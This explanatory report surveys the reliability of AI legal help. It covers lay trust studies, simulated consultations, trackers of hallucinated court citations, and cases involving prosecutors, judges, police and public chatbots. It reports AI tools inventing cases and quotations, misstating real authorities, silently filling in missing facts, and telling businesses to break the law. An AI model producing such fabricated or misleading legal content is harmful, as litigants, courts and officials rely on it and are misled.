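Even experts can be misled on a first reading. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) had models write judgments for the qualifying exam of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. The examiners at first had the impression that the judgments were legally valid, but after grading, every model had zero points for its use of legal provisions. The examiners found the faults, but they were looking for them because they were marking an exam, and a busy lawyer may not check beyond the first impression.

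American public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that misleading summaries are harder to detect than obviously wrong citations. One described asking Westlaw's and LexisNexis's AI tools questions such as whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity as a defense. The answers sounded reasonable and cited real cases, and the lawyer could tell only from having read those cases that they often did not support the answers.

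*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) reports a survey of 380 Indian law students. Those who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their own habit of checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. The researchers interpret checking as a reaction to these encounters, but students who check more may also find more fabricated citations. About 71% of the students had received no formal training in the ethical use of AI, though 82% knew that citing an invented case could put them in contempt of court.

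Familiarity with the subject probably matters too. Schwarcz, Das and colleagues argue in *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) that lawyers often struggle to evaluate AI answers on complex or unfamiliar issues, and that junior lawyers struggle most. The students who did well with Gemini were also unfamiliar with the subject, but they had five short sources to check its answers against. A lawyer with an open-ended research question has no such set of sources and may not know which source is missing.

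### Lay people's confidence in AI advice

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, ran three online experiments with 288 people in the United Kingdom. They wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, modeled on posts to a Reddit advice forum, and collected one answer to each from GPT-4o and one from a lawyer. In the first two experiments, each participant read nine GPT-4o answers and nine lawyer answers, and rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

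| Average rating | AI advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First experiment, source shown | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second experiment, source hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People were slightly more willing to act on the AI's advice than on the lawyers' when the source was hidden. When they could see the source, the difference was no longer statistically significant, mainly because they rated the lawyers' advice higher. People who knew they were reading AI advice rated it no lower, so labelling advice as AI-written may do little to make people cautious. In the third experiment, participants could tell the two kinds of advice apart better than chance.

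The ratings measure confidence, not whether the advice was right. In one published example, a homeowner asked about a council that had refused planning permission for a colored metal fence and insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o accepted that the fence broke the rules and recommended complying. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits normally needs no planning permission, and that the rules don't restrict its color or material unless the property is listed or in a protected area. A homeowner who followed GPT-4o's advice might have given up the fence unnecessarily.

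### Why expert benchmarks may not help people without a lawyer

More people now go to court without a lawyer. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) analyzes civil cases in 89 American federal districts, excluding prisoners' petitions. From 2005 to 2022, the share of cases with a self-represented litigant stayed between 9.5% and 12.1%. In the 2025 fiscal year it was about 17%. The increase was largest in suits that need a lot of drafting. This is consistent with chatbots causing the increase, but other changes since 2022 could have contributed.

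Developers and researchers often say that better legal AI will help self-represented litigants. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Andrew Lou and David Shin of Yale Law School argue that the usual benchmarks cannot support this claim. They distinguish legal reasoning, which means applying the law to a well-formed question, from lawyering, which includes finding that question in a client's story. In a benchmark, an expert has already found the question, so the score is an upper bound on the model's performance. Self-represented litigants need to know the lower bound, which is how well the model performs when they tell the story themselves.

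The argument's first premise is that people without legal training describe their cases differently from lawyers. In a survey the paper cites, American federal judges and court clerks said such litigants leave out important facts or bury them in long narratives. In an experiment with a mock online court, lay people and lawyers wrote up claims from the same facts, and retired judges who did not know who wrote each claim rated the lay versions lower. The second premise is that language models handle such text worse. They tend to overlook facts in the middle of a long prompt, and in one study they filled in missing information 41% of the time without indicating it.

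Lou and Shin add that progress could widen the gap, since training models to reason can make them worse at abstaining. This is the weakest part of the argument, because newer models may also handle messy stories better, and nobody has compared scores on expert and lay questions over several generations of models.

Their own experiment is small. They gave 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark built from law school exams, to three small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini. They then added typing errors to every second, third or fourth word, or surrounded and interrupted the questions with sentences about beautiful scenery. Accuracy generally fell, and the ranking of the models changed. But few people make typing errors that often or describe scenery in a legal question. Neither change removed facts from the questions, so the experiment did not test omissions,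 which are probably the more serious problem for a real litigant.

### Simulated conversations with people in legal trouble

In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) came closer to the conditions that Lou and Shin have in mind, though no real users took part. They started from 65 court decisions about people who had received legal help from someone without a license, in areas such as immigration, foreclosure and bankruptcy. For each decision, they wrote the person's story in the first person, followed by three requests for help. They gave these to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026, including the free and top paid models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered in July 2026.

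A language model classified 58% of the 26,910 replies as legal advice, meaning that the chatbot applied the law to the person's own situation, which most American states reserve for lawyers. Newer models gave such advice significantly more often. The rate was 36 percentage points higher for Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, than for Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025. Escher and colleagues link this to a change in Anthropic's published principles, in which the company had previously told the model to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice. But the two models also differ in size and ability, so the new wording may not be the only cause.

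Overall, 81% of the replies suggested consulting a lawyer or legal aid organization. Most models did so less often after the first message, with a median drop of about 13 percentage points by the second. The paper also says that newer models refer people to lawyers less often, but the evidence for this trend is weak (p = 0.077).

More advice is not necessarily worse for the user, as Taranukhin and Shwartz's example of the appeal deadline showed. The quality of the advice matters more than the amount, so the researchers asked four attorneys to read ten conversations each. The attorneys were less concerned about invented citations than about chatbots that gave advice without first asking for essential facts. In immigration cases, some chatbots suggested steps that would have made the person more visible to the officials trying to deport them. Others asked for sensitive information they did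 not need.

Forty conversations are too few to show how often this happens, and the study did not compare the chatbots with a lawyer, a legal aid website or no help. The second and third messages also followed a fixed script, so a chatbot that asked a good question never got an answer.

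## What court records of false citations show

Court decisions document some of the AI errors that have reached judges. By 23 November 2026, Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, had listed 2,334 cases from dozens of countries in which someone relied on false material from AI, usually fake citations. Experiments cannot show how often such errors reach judges, and the list gives only limited evidence of this because it contains only errors that someone noticed and a court wrote about.

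### How the database is built

Charlotin teaches legal data analysis at HEC Paris and Sciences Po. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, an ABA Journal profile (Robert, 2026), reports that he began collecting cases in April 2025, when he noticed how little data there was on hallucinations in legal work. He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. Each entry in his collection gives the court, the date, the party who used AI, the tool if known, the kind of error and the outcome. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca* lists ten instances of fabricated case law, seven of misrepresented case law and one false quotation.

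Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers cases in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An accusation by the other side is normally not enough for inclusion. Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which one side alleged AI use and nobody confirmed it, which he calls a judgment call. He does not try to cover all false citations or all use of AI in court.

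Some of the oldest entries are borderline, so the total of 2,334 is not a count of filings with invented cases. In May 2023, an appeal court in Western Australia found that a man without a lawyer had cited fictitious authorities, but said only that he might have had help, "perhaps" from a program such as ChatGPT. An entry from Manchester that month relies on a report in the Law Society Gazette, and it is unclear whether any formal decision exists. In Brazil, the electoral court fined a lawyer who had asked to intervene in a case and attached a fable co-written with ChatGPT to the request.

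Many errors never reach the list. An error appears only if the other side or the judge notices it, the judge discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. If a lawyer withdraws a bad citation after a call from the other side, or the case settles first, there is usually no decision to find. Bad advice that a client follows without going to court doesn't appear either.

Access to court decisions also differs between countries. According to the legal software vendor Vaquill, 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed as of 10 October 2026 were American. Charlotin told the ABA Journal that his American coverage is particularly strong because court information is more accessible in the US. The American share of 68% therefore can't show that Americans make this mistake more often than other people.

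### Whether AI caused the error

A false citation does not prove that anyone used AI. In *State v. Smith*, 322 Neb. 892, decided on 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a brief for a criminal appeal. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) describes the passage, at pages 913 to 914 of the opinion. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist and that she had not checked them well enough. She could not explain how they got there, but said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of the brief. The court did not determine where the citations came from. It removed them and the arguments that depended on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel.

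Her denial doesn't settle the question, as Newsroom America points out. It also covers only the writing. A lawyer could write every word of a brief and still take a case from an AI summary on a search page, which is apparently how a British prosecutor cited a nonexistent case in 2026. Nothing in the account suggests this happened in *Smith*, but it is one reason courts may struggle to establish where a false citation came from.

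The LLM Production Incident Tracker, a public tracker run by the firm Axis Intelligence, nevertheless counted *Smith* as an AI failure, one of 48 documented incidents. The entry mentioned the lawyer's denial but listed generative AI as the system involved, although the tracker's rules exclude judgments that do not establish where a false citation came from.

Courts often don't need to decide whether AI produced a false citation, because lawyers must check their citations whatever the source. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal before the Nebraska Supreme Court, the husband's brief contained numerous nonexistent or inaccurate citations and quotations. According to the opinion, the other side attributed them to AI. The court struck the brief, dismissed the appeal and referred the lawyer for discipline. With decisions like these, a tracker of AI errors that infers AI use from a false citation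 will count some ordinary carelessness, while one that requires proof will miss some AI errors.

### Who gets caught

Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate tracker for the United Kingdom, which offers a more detailed breakdown. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that it reached 100 entries in late October 2026. In February 2025, he knew of only two or three British cases and expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now.

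Lee provisionally classifies 64% of the entries as involving people without a lawyer, 18% as involving lawyers or their teams, and 18% as mixed or unclear. The first group includes lawyers who represented themselves and companies without a lawyer. The Employment Tribunal accounts for 24% of the entries, the First-tier Tribunal for 21%, the High Court for 17% and the Upper Tribunal for 16%.

Lee warns against inferring too much from these figures. The tracker includes confirmed, suspected and disputed AI errors, and related false citations, so an entry does not establish that a person used AI, was dishonest or committed misconduct. The 100 entries also may not represent 100 separate judgments.

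The Guardian described a similar pattern on 3 November 2026, with dozens of cases that year, mostly involving people without legal qualifications who represented themselves, often in employment tribunals. guestposter (2026) quotes the passage in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*, a blog post that compares relying on AI in court to falling for a scam.

Lawyers may be much less likely than lay people to file false citations, but Lee says that the tracker cannot establish this. A comparison would need the number of AI-assisted filings from each group and would have to allow for differences in scrutiny. Shah and Levy (2026) note in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that judges in American federal courts screen self-represented people's complaints for frivolous claims. This closer reading probably exposes more of their false citations, although lawyers more often face a professional opponent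 who can check their filings.

### Whether the number is falling

In late December 2025, Charlotin's database contained about 712 decisions, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Riana Pfefferkorn, who used the database to study the lawyers involved for *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, told Bloomberg that the problem was "metastasizing in size".

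Eleven months later, the number of cases seemed to be falling. Charlotin had found 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth, which was then less than eight weeks old. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. He also told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered". He has developed an automated citation checker and offers demonstrations of it, so he has no obvious commercial reason to play down the problem.

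Better models are a plausible explanation. In the Thai test of November 2026, the best models invented almost no sections of law. But Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, which the free version of ChatGPT used in late 2025, invented case citations more often than the best version from mid-2024. If many self-represented litigants use free chatbots, improvements in the strongest models may take a while to reach them.

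Reporting delays could also make the number of cases appear to decline. A case enters the count only when Charlotin learns of it, so the latest quarters will look low at first. Comparing counts made at different times gives an idea of how low. Demir reports that 1,264 of the 2,203 cases listed on 19 October 2026 were from that year, which leaves 939 from earlier years. The quarterly figures give the same split for November.

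| Date of the count | All cases | Cases from 2026 | Cases from earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | 712 | 0 | 712 |
| 19 October 2026 | 2,203 | 1,264 | 939 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | 1,390 | 944 |

About 712 cases were known in December 2025. The count of cases from before 2026 has since risen to 944, so the December count missed about a quarter of them. Better searching may explain some of the increase, but recording delays on this scale could easily make cases falsely appear to decline in the most recent months.

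The evidence for the third quarter is less clear, because delays in recording cases could account for much of the apparent fall. Between 19 October and 23 November, the number of known cases from the first three quarters rose by at least 9, and probably by no more than about 50 if fourth-quarter cases arrived at a steady pace. The third quarter would need 59 more cases to match the second and 86 more to match the first. The difference between the first and second quarters is small enough to be due to chance, and the 117 cases from the fourth quarter provide almost no evidence about the trend yet.

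The count could also fall without any improvement in the models. Lawyers may check AI output more carefully now that so many have been sanctioned, or judges may have grown tired of writing about a familiar error. Decisions also come later than the filings they discuss. In *Mata*, nearly four months passed between the filing and the sanction, so a real fall in the third quarter of 2026 would partly reflect what people filed in the spring. A recount in mid-2027 of the same quarters would show whether the decline was real, but not what caused it.

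### Real cases and false claims about them

Fake citations could become rarer without legal filings becoming more accurate. On 16 November 2026, Texas Lawyer reported that fake citations were declining, under a headline suggesting that subtler errors may be replacing them. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had already observed in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of law.

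According to Demir, 933 of the 2,203 cases in the October database, or 42%, involved a real authority cited for a point it does not support. That figure covers all years, so it can't show whether these errors are increasing. *Mata* had seven of them in 2023. A quarterly count of each kind of error would be a better test, and Charlotin's database can be downloaded as a spreadsheet to make one. Even then, the share of misstatements could rise just because there were fewer invented cases. Misstatements are also harder to detect than invented cases, so the database probably misses more of them.

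According to *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), a lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case from 13 November 2026, removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations in a brief but left the false statements of law in place. This made the errors harder to detect. Anyone can check a quotation by searching the judgment for its words, but to check a claim without quotation marks, someone has to read the judgment and decide whether it supports the claim.

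Professional tools can produce this kind of error too. The best-documented example is *United States v. Farris*, which the Sixth Circuit decided on 3 April 2026. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a federal drug case in Kentucky, and the trial judge increased his sentencing level for his leadership role. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, appealed against the increase. Howe had a staff member upload case documents to CoCounsel, the AI product that comes with Westlaw, to create a first draft of the brief. He then worked on the draft for six hours, and prepared the reply brief in the same way.

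The judges first became suspicious because the main brief's file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". The brief attributed three quotations to real authorities that did not contain them. One accompanied a claim that the court had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. The brief also attributed to *United States v. Anthony* a statement that there was no evidence the defendant had directed anyone. The defendant in *Anthony* had conceded that he was a director and supervisor, and the court had ruled for him on an unrelated point about how to count participants.

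Howe admitted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not checked the draft properly. He had practised for 40 years without being disciplined, and said he had never used CoCounsel this way for an appeal brief before. The court wrote that citing real authorities "does not absolve him". It refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent the opinion to those responsible for discipline. It also ordered new briefs from a new lawyer, which delayed Farris's appeal.

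The errors are the same kind that Magesh and colleagues found in legal research tools in 2024, and the court cites their study to warn lawyers about products from trusted companies. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites *Farris* as an example of a tool hallucinating even though it searches legal sources. Howe's firm acquired CoCounsel in August 2025, so the problem outlasted the products tested in 2024. The case does not show how often CoCounsel makes such errors, because courts do not write opinions about correct drafts. Thomson Reuters has since released a new version.

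A second case suggests that *Farris* was not unique. According to Demir, on 2 October 2026 a federal court in New York reviewed filings in *Mercante v. Tarzia* whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

The file name in *Farris* also shows how much detection can depend on luck. The judges found the false quotations when they reviewed the brief, but the file name had already given them a reason to look closely. They might have checked an identical brief with an ordinary file name less carefully.

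### The missing denominator

The number of cases can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. As a rough substitute, Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 documented hallucination cases with the roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, which gives about one in 42,000. That figure makes the risk look far too small, because most of the 40 million cases probably involved no AI-written filing, and many would have needed no legal research.

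Shah and Levy provide a better starting point. They drew 200 random federal civil complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026, 1,600 in all, from a public archive of court documents and ran each one through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-written text. The program flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, and the share it flagged then rose every year.

| Year of complaint | Flagged as containing AI-written text |
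|---|---|
| 2019 to 2022 | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | 18.0% |

With 200 complaints per year, the true share for early 2026 could be from about 13% to 24%. It may be even higher, because the archive underrepresents complaints from self-represented people, who may be more likely to use AI. The archive depends on uploads by users of a browser extension, who are mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers.

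Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* calls AI-detection software a suspect research method and objects that the study treats self-represented litigants as a burden on the courts. The program flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which is good evidence that it rarely mistakes ordinary legal writing for AI. That result doesn't show how well the program handles text that a person wrote and AI polished, or that AI wrote and a person polished. The response also wrongly describes the 1,600 complaints as filings by self-represented litigants, though lawyers filed some of them.

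*The New Pro Se* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 13.9% of complaints by self-represented plaintiffs since generative AI became widely available. It identifies AI writing by features of style instead of using a commercial detector, and subtracts the rate at which this method flags older complaints. The estimate covers civil rights and certain statutory cases, and excludes complaints written on standard forms. The flagged complaints contained more citations than the others, which gives AI more opportunities to get one wrong. They were also more likely to be dismissed, though the abstract does not report whether false citations contributed.

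Shah and Levy's figures allow a rough estimate of how often AI-written filings lead to a documented case. Their data contain about 210,000 federal civil cases a year, excluding prisoners' cases. If 18% of the complaints include AI-written text, that is about 38,000 a year. Charlotin had found 1,390 cases worldwide from 2026, perhaps 950 of them American. Even if all 950 came from federal civil cases, they would equal less than 3% of those 38,000. The real percentage must be lower, because many of the 950 come from state courts, which handle over 90% of American civil litigation.

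This supports Charlotin's view that there are few cases relative to the amount of AI use. But the estimate covers only errors that someone caught and a court discussed, and there is no good estimate of what fraction of all false citations those are. The true rate would be twice as high if the fraction were one in two, and twenty times as high if it were one in twenty.

The same figures give little evidence that better models had made documented errors rarer, relative to AI use, by early 2026. The share of complaints with AI-written text rose by about 70% between 2025 and early 2026. Charlotin's count of cases roughly doubled, from at most about 870 in 2025 to a yearly pace of about 1,700 in the first three quarters of 2026. If AI-written filings had become much less likely to lead to such cases, the count should have grown more slowly than AI use. The comparison is crude because it sets American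 complaints against decisions from around the world, and because Charlotin's searches have probably improved.

Complaints are also a poor place to look for false citations because they mainly set out facts and claims, while briefs argue the law. A better study would draw a random sample of briefs, check every citation against its source, and record whether a lawyer wrote each one. Shah and Levy plan to use the text of court filings to measure how often hallucinated citations appear in them. That would count the errors that judges and opponents missed as well as those they caught.

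## Reliance on AI by courts, prosecutors and public bodies

When a party cites an invented case in a court filing, the other side has a reason to look for mistakes, and a judge usually reads the filing too. A prosecutor's internal decision, a judge's own order or a city's advice to shopkeepers may get no such check before it takes effect. The people affected may not know that an official used AI, so they have little reason to suspect an invented rule. Several such errors have come to light since 2024, and opponents, journalists and an academic found most of them.

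### Invented cases from English prosecutors

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales and also represents foreign authorities in extradition cases. In 2026 the High Court twice dealt with invented cases in CPS documents. Two matters are few compared with the 100 entries in Lee's British tracker, but in both the state was using its power to detain or prosecute someone.

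In the first case, the CPS cited two court decisions that do not exist, according to *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania* (Sweeting, 2026). That judgment dismissed appeals by Andreea-Maria Tobosaru and Ionut-Andrei Tofan against extradition to Romania, where they faced short prison sentences. English law allows the extradition of a convicted person only for a sentence of at least four months, and the two argued that each offence had to reach that minimum by itself. The House of Lords had already ruled in *Pilecki v Poland* that courts should look at the total. In a document filed on 3 June 2025, the CPS cited the two nonexistent decisions, *Vlad v Romania* and *Jeziorski v Poland*, to show that courts still followed *Pilecki*.

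Nine days later, a barrister on the same side repeated the two cases in a second document. In September a judge gave permission for the appeals to go ahead without anyone noticing the problem. The barrister later failed to find the cases and told the CPS, shortly before the other side's lawyers raised the same point on 3 February 2026. By then the false citations had stood for eight months. A new written argument dated 2 February left them out, with no explanation to the court. Lee warns in Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* that later readers may assume someone has checked a case only because it has appeared more than once.

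The CPS told Sweeting that the citations had probably come from AI, but that the critical error was the reviewing lawyer's failure to check the document. Managers checked 78 other cases handled by the same lawyer and found nothing similar. A clean result in 78 cases can't rule out an error rate of 3% or 4%, and the check did not cover other lawyers. The CPS also reminded its extradition lawyers of their duty to the court, reviewed its procedures and judged the risk of a repeat to be low. Sweeting does not name the tool or mention any test of it before use.

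The CPS's letter of explanation, dated 3 March, wrongly told the court that the barrister had not noticed the false cases before the other side did. The CPS corrected the error on 9 June, after the draft judgment had repeated it.

The second case concerned a boy, known as LYC, whom the CPS was prosecuting for a sexual offence allegedly committed when he was 11. He asked the High Court to overturn the decision to continue the prosecution. Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the senior crown prosecutor who wrote the record of that decision referred three times to a 2024 authority, *R v J*, that does not exist.

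The claim had reached the High Court by 15 July 2026, when *LYC -v- The Director of Public Prosecutions (anonymity order)* (MacDonald, 2026) dealt with the boy's request for anonymity. In a witness statement of 15 October, the prosecutor said that the citation was an error and that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real 2009 House of Lords decision on the criminal responsibility of children. The boy's lawyers replied that the principles she had cited weren't in *JTB* either, and that they were wrong in law. If they were right about *JTB*, the prosecutor had replaced a fabricated citation with a misgrounded one.

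The two judges called the episode "unsatisfactory" but decided that it made no difference. In their view, the question was whether the principles in the record were correct, regardless of which case she had cited for them. The boy's barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected the barrister's criticisms of the others. They dismissed the claim without explaining how *R v J* came to be in the record, so the ruling does not establish that AI invented it.

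The judges' approach is reasonable for deciding whether a decision was lawful, since a bad citation doesn't make a correct rule wrong. But it gives officials little incentive to check their citations. The lawyers in *Mata* paid a penalty and the lawyer in *Farris* lost his fee, while Rose reports no action against the CPS. The false case also appeared in a record of the prosecutor's own reasoning, not in an argument written for a court. Most people facing prosecution never challenge the charging decision in the High Court, and without a challenge, nobody outside the CPS may ever check the authorities in such a record.

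### A victim's statement written to make the judge weep

The Court of Appeal dealt with a different kind of misuse in *R v Gibson*, decided on 22 September 2026. A police officer had used Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, to produce a victim's personal statement (Dolan and Hill, 2026, *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*). In England, a victim can make such a statement about the effects of a crime, and the judge may consider it when sentencing.

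The officer uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview to Copilot and asked for the most impactful statement possible, to put the offence in the higher harm category for sentencing. The officer then pasted in part of the sentencing guideline and told Copilot that the goal was "the highest sentence and the most tear‑jerking" statement. The defendant, Jerome Gibson, had pleaded guilty to offences including grievous bodily harm and threatening someone with a blade. He received 44 months in prison and sought permission to appeal, partly on the ground that the prosecution had relied on an AI-written statement.

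That ground failed because the sentencing judge had seen through the rhetoric and used only a few facts, chiefly that Gibson wore a balaclava and that the victim feared he would kill her. She had said both in her interview. The Court of Appeal nevertheless called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and ruled that police should never prepare any witness statement this way, and that nobody should rely on such a statement in a criminal case. The officer has left frontline duties and is under investigation over this and other cases.

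A test for hallucinations would not have prevented this, because the court was satisfied that the facts the judge used were genuine, and there were no citations to check. Copilot produced what the officer asked for, and a more capable model might have written a statement that was harder for the judge to see through. The useful safeguard is to compare the statement with the interview and have the victim confirm that it is her own account.

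The barristers Dolan and Hill argue that the court objected to the corruption of evidence and that AI was only the means. Police officers have long written up statements for witnesses, which is proper if the content is accurate, free of argument and adopted by the witness as true. Dolan and Hill are right about the principle, but AI lets an officer with no skill in advocacy turn an interview into a polished plea in minutes, so statements that argue a case could spread more easily than before.

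They suggest changing the declaration at the end of a witness statement so that the signatory either confirms that AI did not produce the statement or discloses that AI helped. House of Lords committees recently adopted a disclosure rule for written evidence, and some coroners have issued their own directions on AI. With disclosure, the defence would at least know when to ask for the prompts, which were the most damaging evidence in *Gibson*.

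### Judges who withdrew their own orders

A party that receives a flawed order can appeal or ask the judge to correct it, but the order binds the party in the meantime. In July 2025, two American federal judges withdrew orders after the parties pointed out errors.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholders' suit against the drug company CorMedix. A lawyer for the company then wrote to him that the opinion got the outcomes of some cases wrong and contained quotations that were not in the cases it cited. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public schools. The state's lawyers found that his order named people who were not parties, misquoted the law and relied on declarations that were not in the record.

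The public learned the cause only because Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges. In replies released in October 2025, Neals said a law student intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, and Wingate said a law clerk had used the search chatbot Perplexity to help draft the order. Both drafts went onto the public docket before the usual review.

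Neals's chambers had already prohibited this use of AI, so there was no approved tool to test. He has since put the prohibition in writing. Wingate now requires a second independent review of each draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached. If someone reads the printouts, this should catch invented cases and false quotations, but not omissions.

Neither order carried any notice that AI had helped to write it. English practice is similar. Under the UK Judiciary's guidance, judges generally don't have to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. There is a case for that rule, because a judge is responsible for the reasons given, whether the first draft came from a clerk, a textbook or a chatbot. But litigants know roughly what mistakes to expect from a clerk, and if they don't know that a chatbot was involved, they may not think to check whether each quotation is real.

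AI use among American judges is no longer unusual. *From Process to Evidence* cites a recent survey in which more than 60% of 112 responding federal judges reported using at least one AI tool, and 30% used AI for legal research. Even if the respondents were a random sample of federal judges, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way. Judges interested in AI may also have been more likely to reply. The figures cover AI tools of any kind and do not measure how many judges let AI draft their orders.

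### Official advice and commissioned reports

When a public body makes an error outside court, there may be no opposing party to challenge it. New York City launched a chatbot on its MyCity website in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was supposed to draw on the city's web pages for businesses.

In March 2024, Colin Lecher reported for the news site The Markup that New York City's chatbot was telling people to break the law. It told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips, landlords that they did not have to accept tenants with housing vouchers, and shops that they could refuse cash. All three answers were wrong in New York City, and a city inspector could have spotted the errors in minutes. Any tests officials ran on such basic rules before the launch did not prevent the chatbot's release.

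The city described the chatbot as a pilot, added stronger warnings and left it online. Mayor Eric Adams defended it by saying the technology needed live use to improve. That argument is weak for legal advice, because the mistakes harm people other than those running the trial. A worker whose employer kept the tips might never learn that advice on a city website had allowed it. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that he would shut the chatbot down, citing its poor performance and its cost.

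Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that penalizes welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist. It also attributed an invented quotation to the judge in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a case about Robodebt, the government's unlawful scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments.

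The department published a corrected version in October 2025. It disclosed Deloitte's use of GPT-4o, which the first version had not mentioned, and Deloitte agreed to give up the last part of its fee. The department maintained that the findings and recommendations had not changed. That may be true, since much of the review was about how the system worked, but if the conclusions stayed the same after the sources were removed, they can't have relied much on those sources.

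Neither the department nor Deloitte caught the false quotation before publication, although either could have done so by finding the judgment and searching it. A government that buys a report usually relies on the consultant to check it, and the consultant may assume that the client will read the draft closely. The people whose benefits depended on the system had no part in checking the report. Rudge found the errors because he knew the field well enough to recognize that a colleague had not written a book attributed to her.

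### Why an approved tool may not suit the task

New York's state courts set AI rules for their own staff before any comparable scandal occurred there. Their 2025 *Interim AI Policy* applies to every judge and court employee and requires AI training. James Bryan Williams, who works for one of the state's appeals courts, analyzes the policy in *From Process to Evidence*.

The courts' technology division decides which AI products staff may use. Its approval means that a product is technologically safe, but not that it is suitable for any particular task. Under the policy, general-purpose AI models, both public and private, are unsuitable for legal research and legal writing because they may produce false citations and analysis. A private model can keep a confidential case file from leaking, but it can still invent cases because secure storage does not affect how the model generates text.

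To decide whether a tool suits a task, a court would need to know how often the tool fails, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them. A security review measures none of these. Suppose a secure research tool omits a controlling case from 4 of every 100 memos, and clerks notice one of the four omissions. Three memos in every 100 would then reach a judge without the controlling case. These numbers are invented, and Williams argues that nobody has the real ones. Existing studies measure how often particular tools fail at one point in time, but not how serious the failures are or how many of them reviewers catch.

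Under the New York committee's recommendations, a judge may delegate drafting to AI, but not judgment, and should independently validate the output before relying on it. It is clear how to validate a quotation, but to find a missing authority the judge would have to redo the research. One New York judge has already called the neglect of controlling decisions from the state's own appeals courts a major problem in AI-generated filings. A judge who used a similar tool would run the same risk, without an opposing lawyer to supply the missing case before the decision.

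The policy treats translation and transcription as less sensitive than drafting, which is sensible for a letter about courthouse parking but less so for testimony. If a transcript drops the word "not" from a witness's answer, the mistake could matter more than a bad citation, and a judge who reads only the transcript cannot detect it. How well a translation tool works also depends on the language, so a good result in Spanish is weak evidence that the tool will work well in Haitian Creole.

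Williams attributes the lack of evidence partly to how the courts organized the work. The advisory committee behind the policy, created in April 2024, consists of judges, administrators, lawyers and academics who serve when their other duties allow. It can write guidance but is not set up to run tests. Individual judges are therefore left to assess reliability themselves, and at least one has improvised experiments on an AI tool while deciding a case. Williams calls this a misallocation and wants computer scientists to supply shared tests that courts can run on their own private data.

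The New York approach is defensible because a court can't wait for perfect evidence while its staff are already using chatbots at home. Banning general-purpose models from legal research also prevents the kind of mistake that Neals's intern made if people obey the ban, but Neals had a similar rule and the intern broke it. Nor does a ban help a court choose between two specialist legal products that may both pass the security review.

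### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to requiring evidence about the task itself. Its high-risk category includes AI systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case, as well as systems intended for similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. Purely administrative help, such as removing names from judgments or assigning staff, is not included. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, add that a human must still make the final decision.

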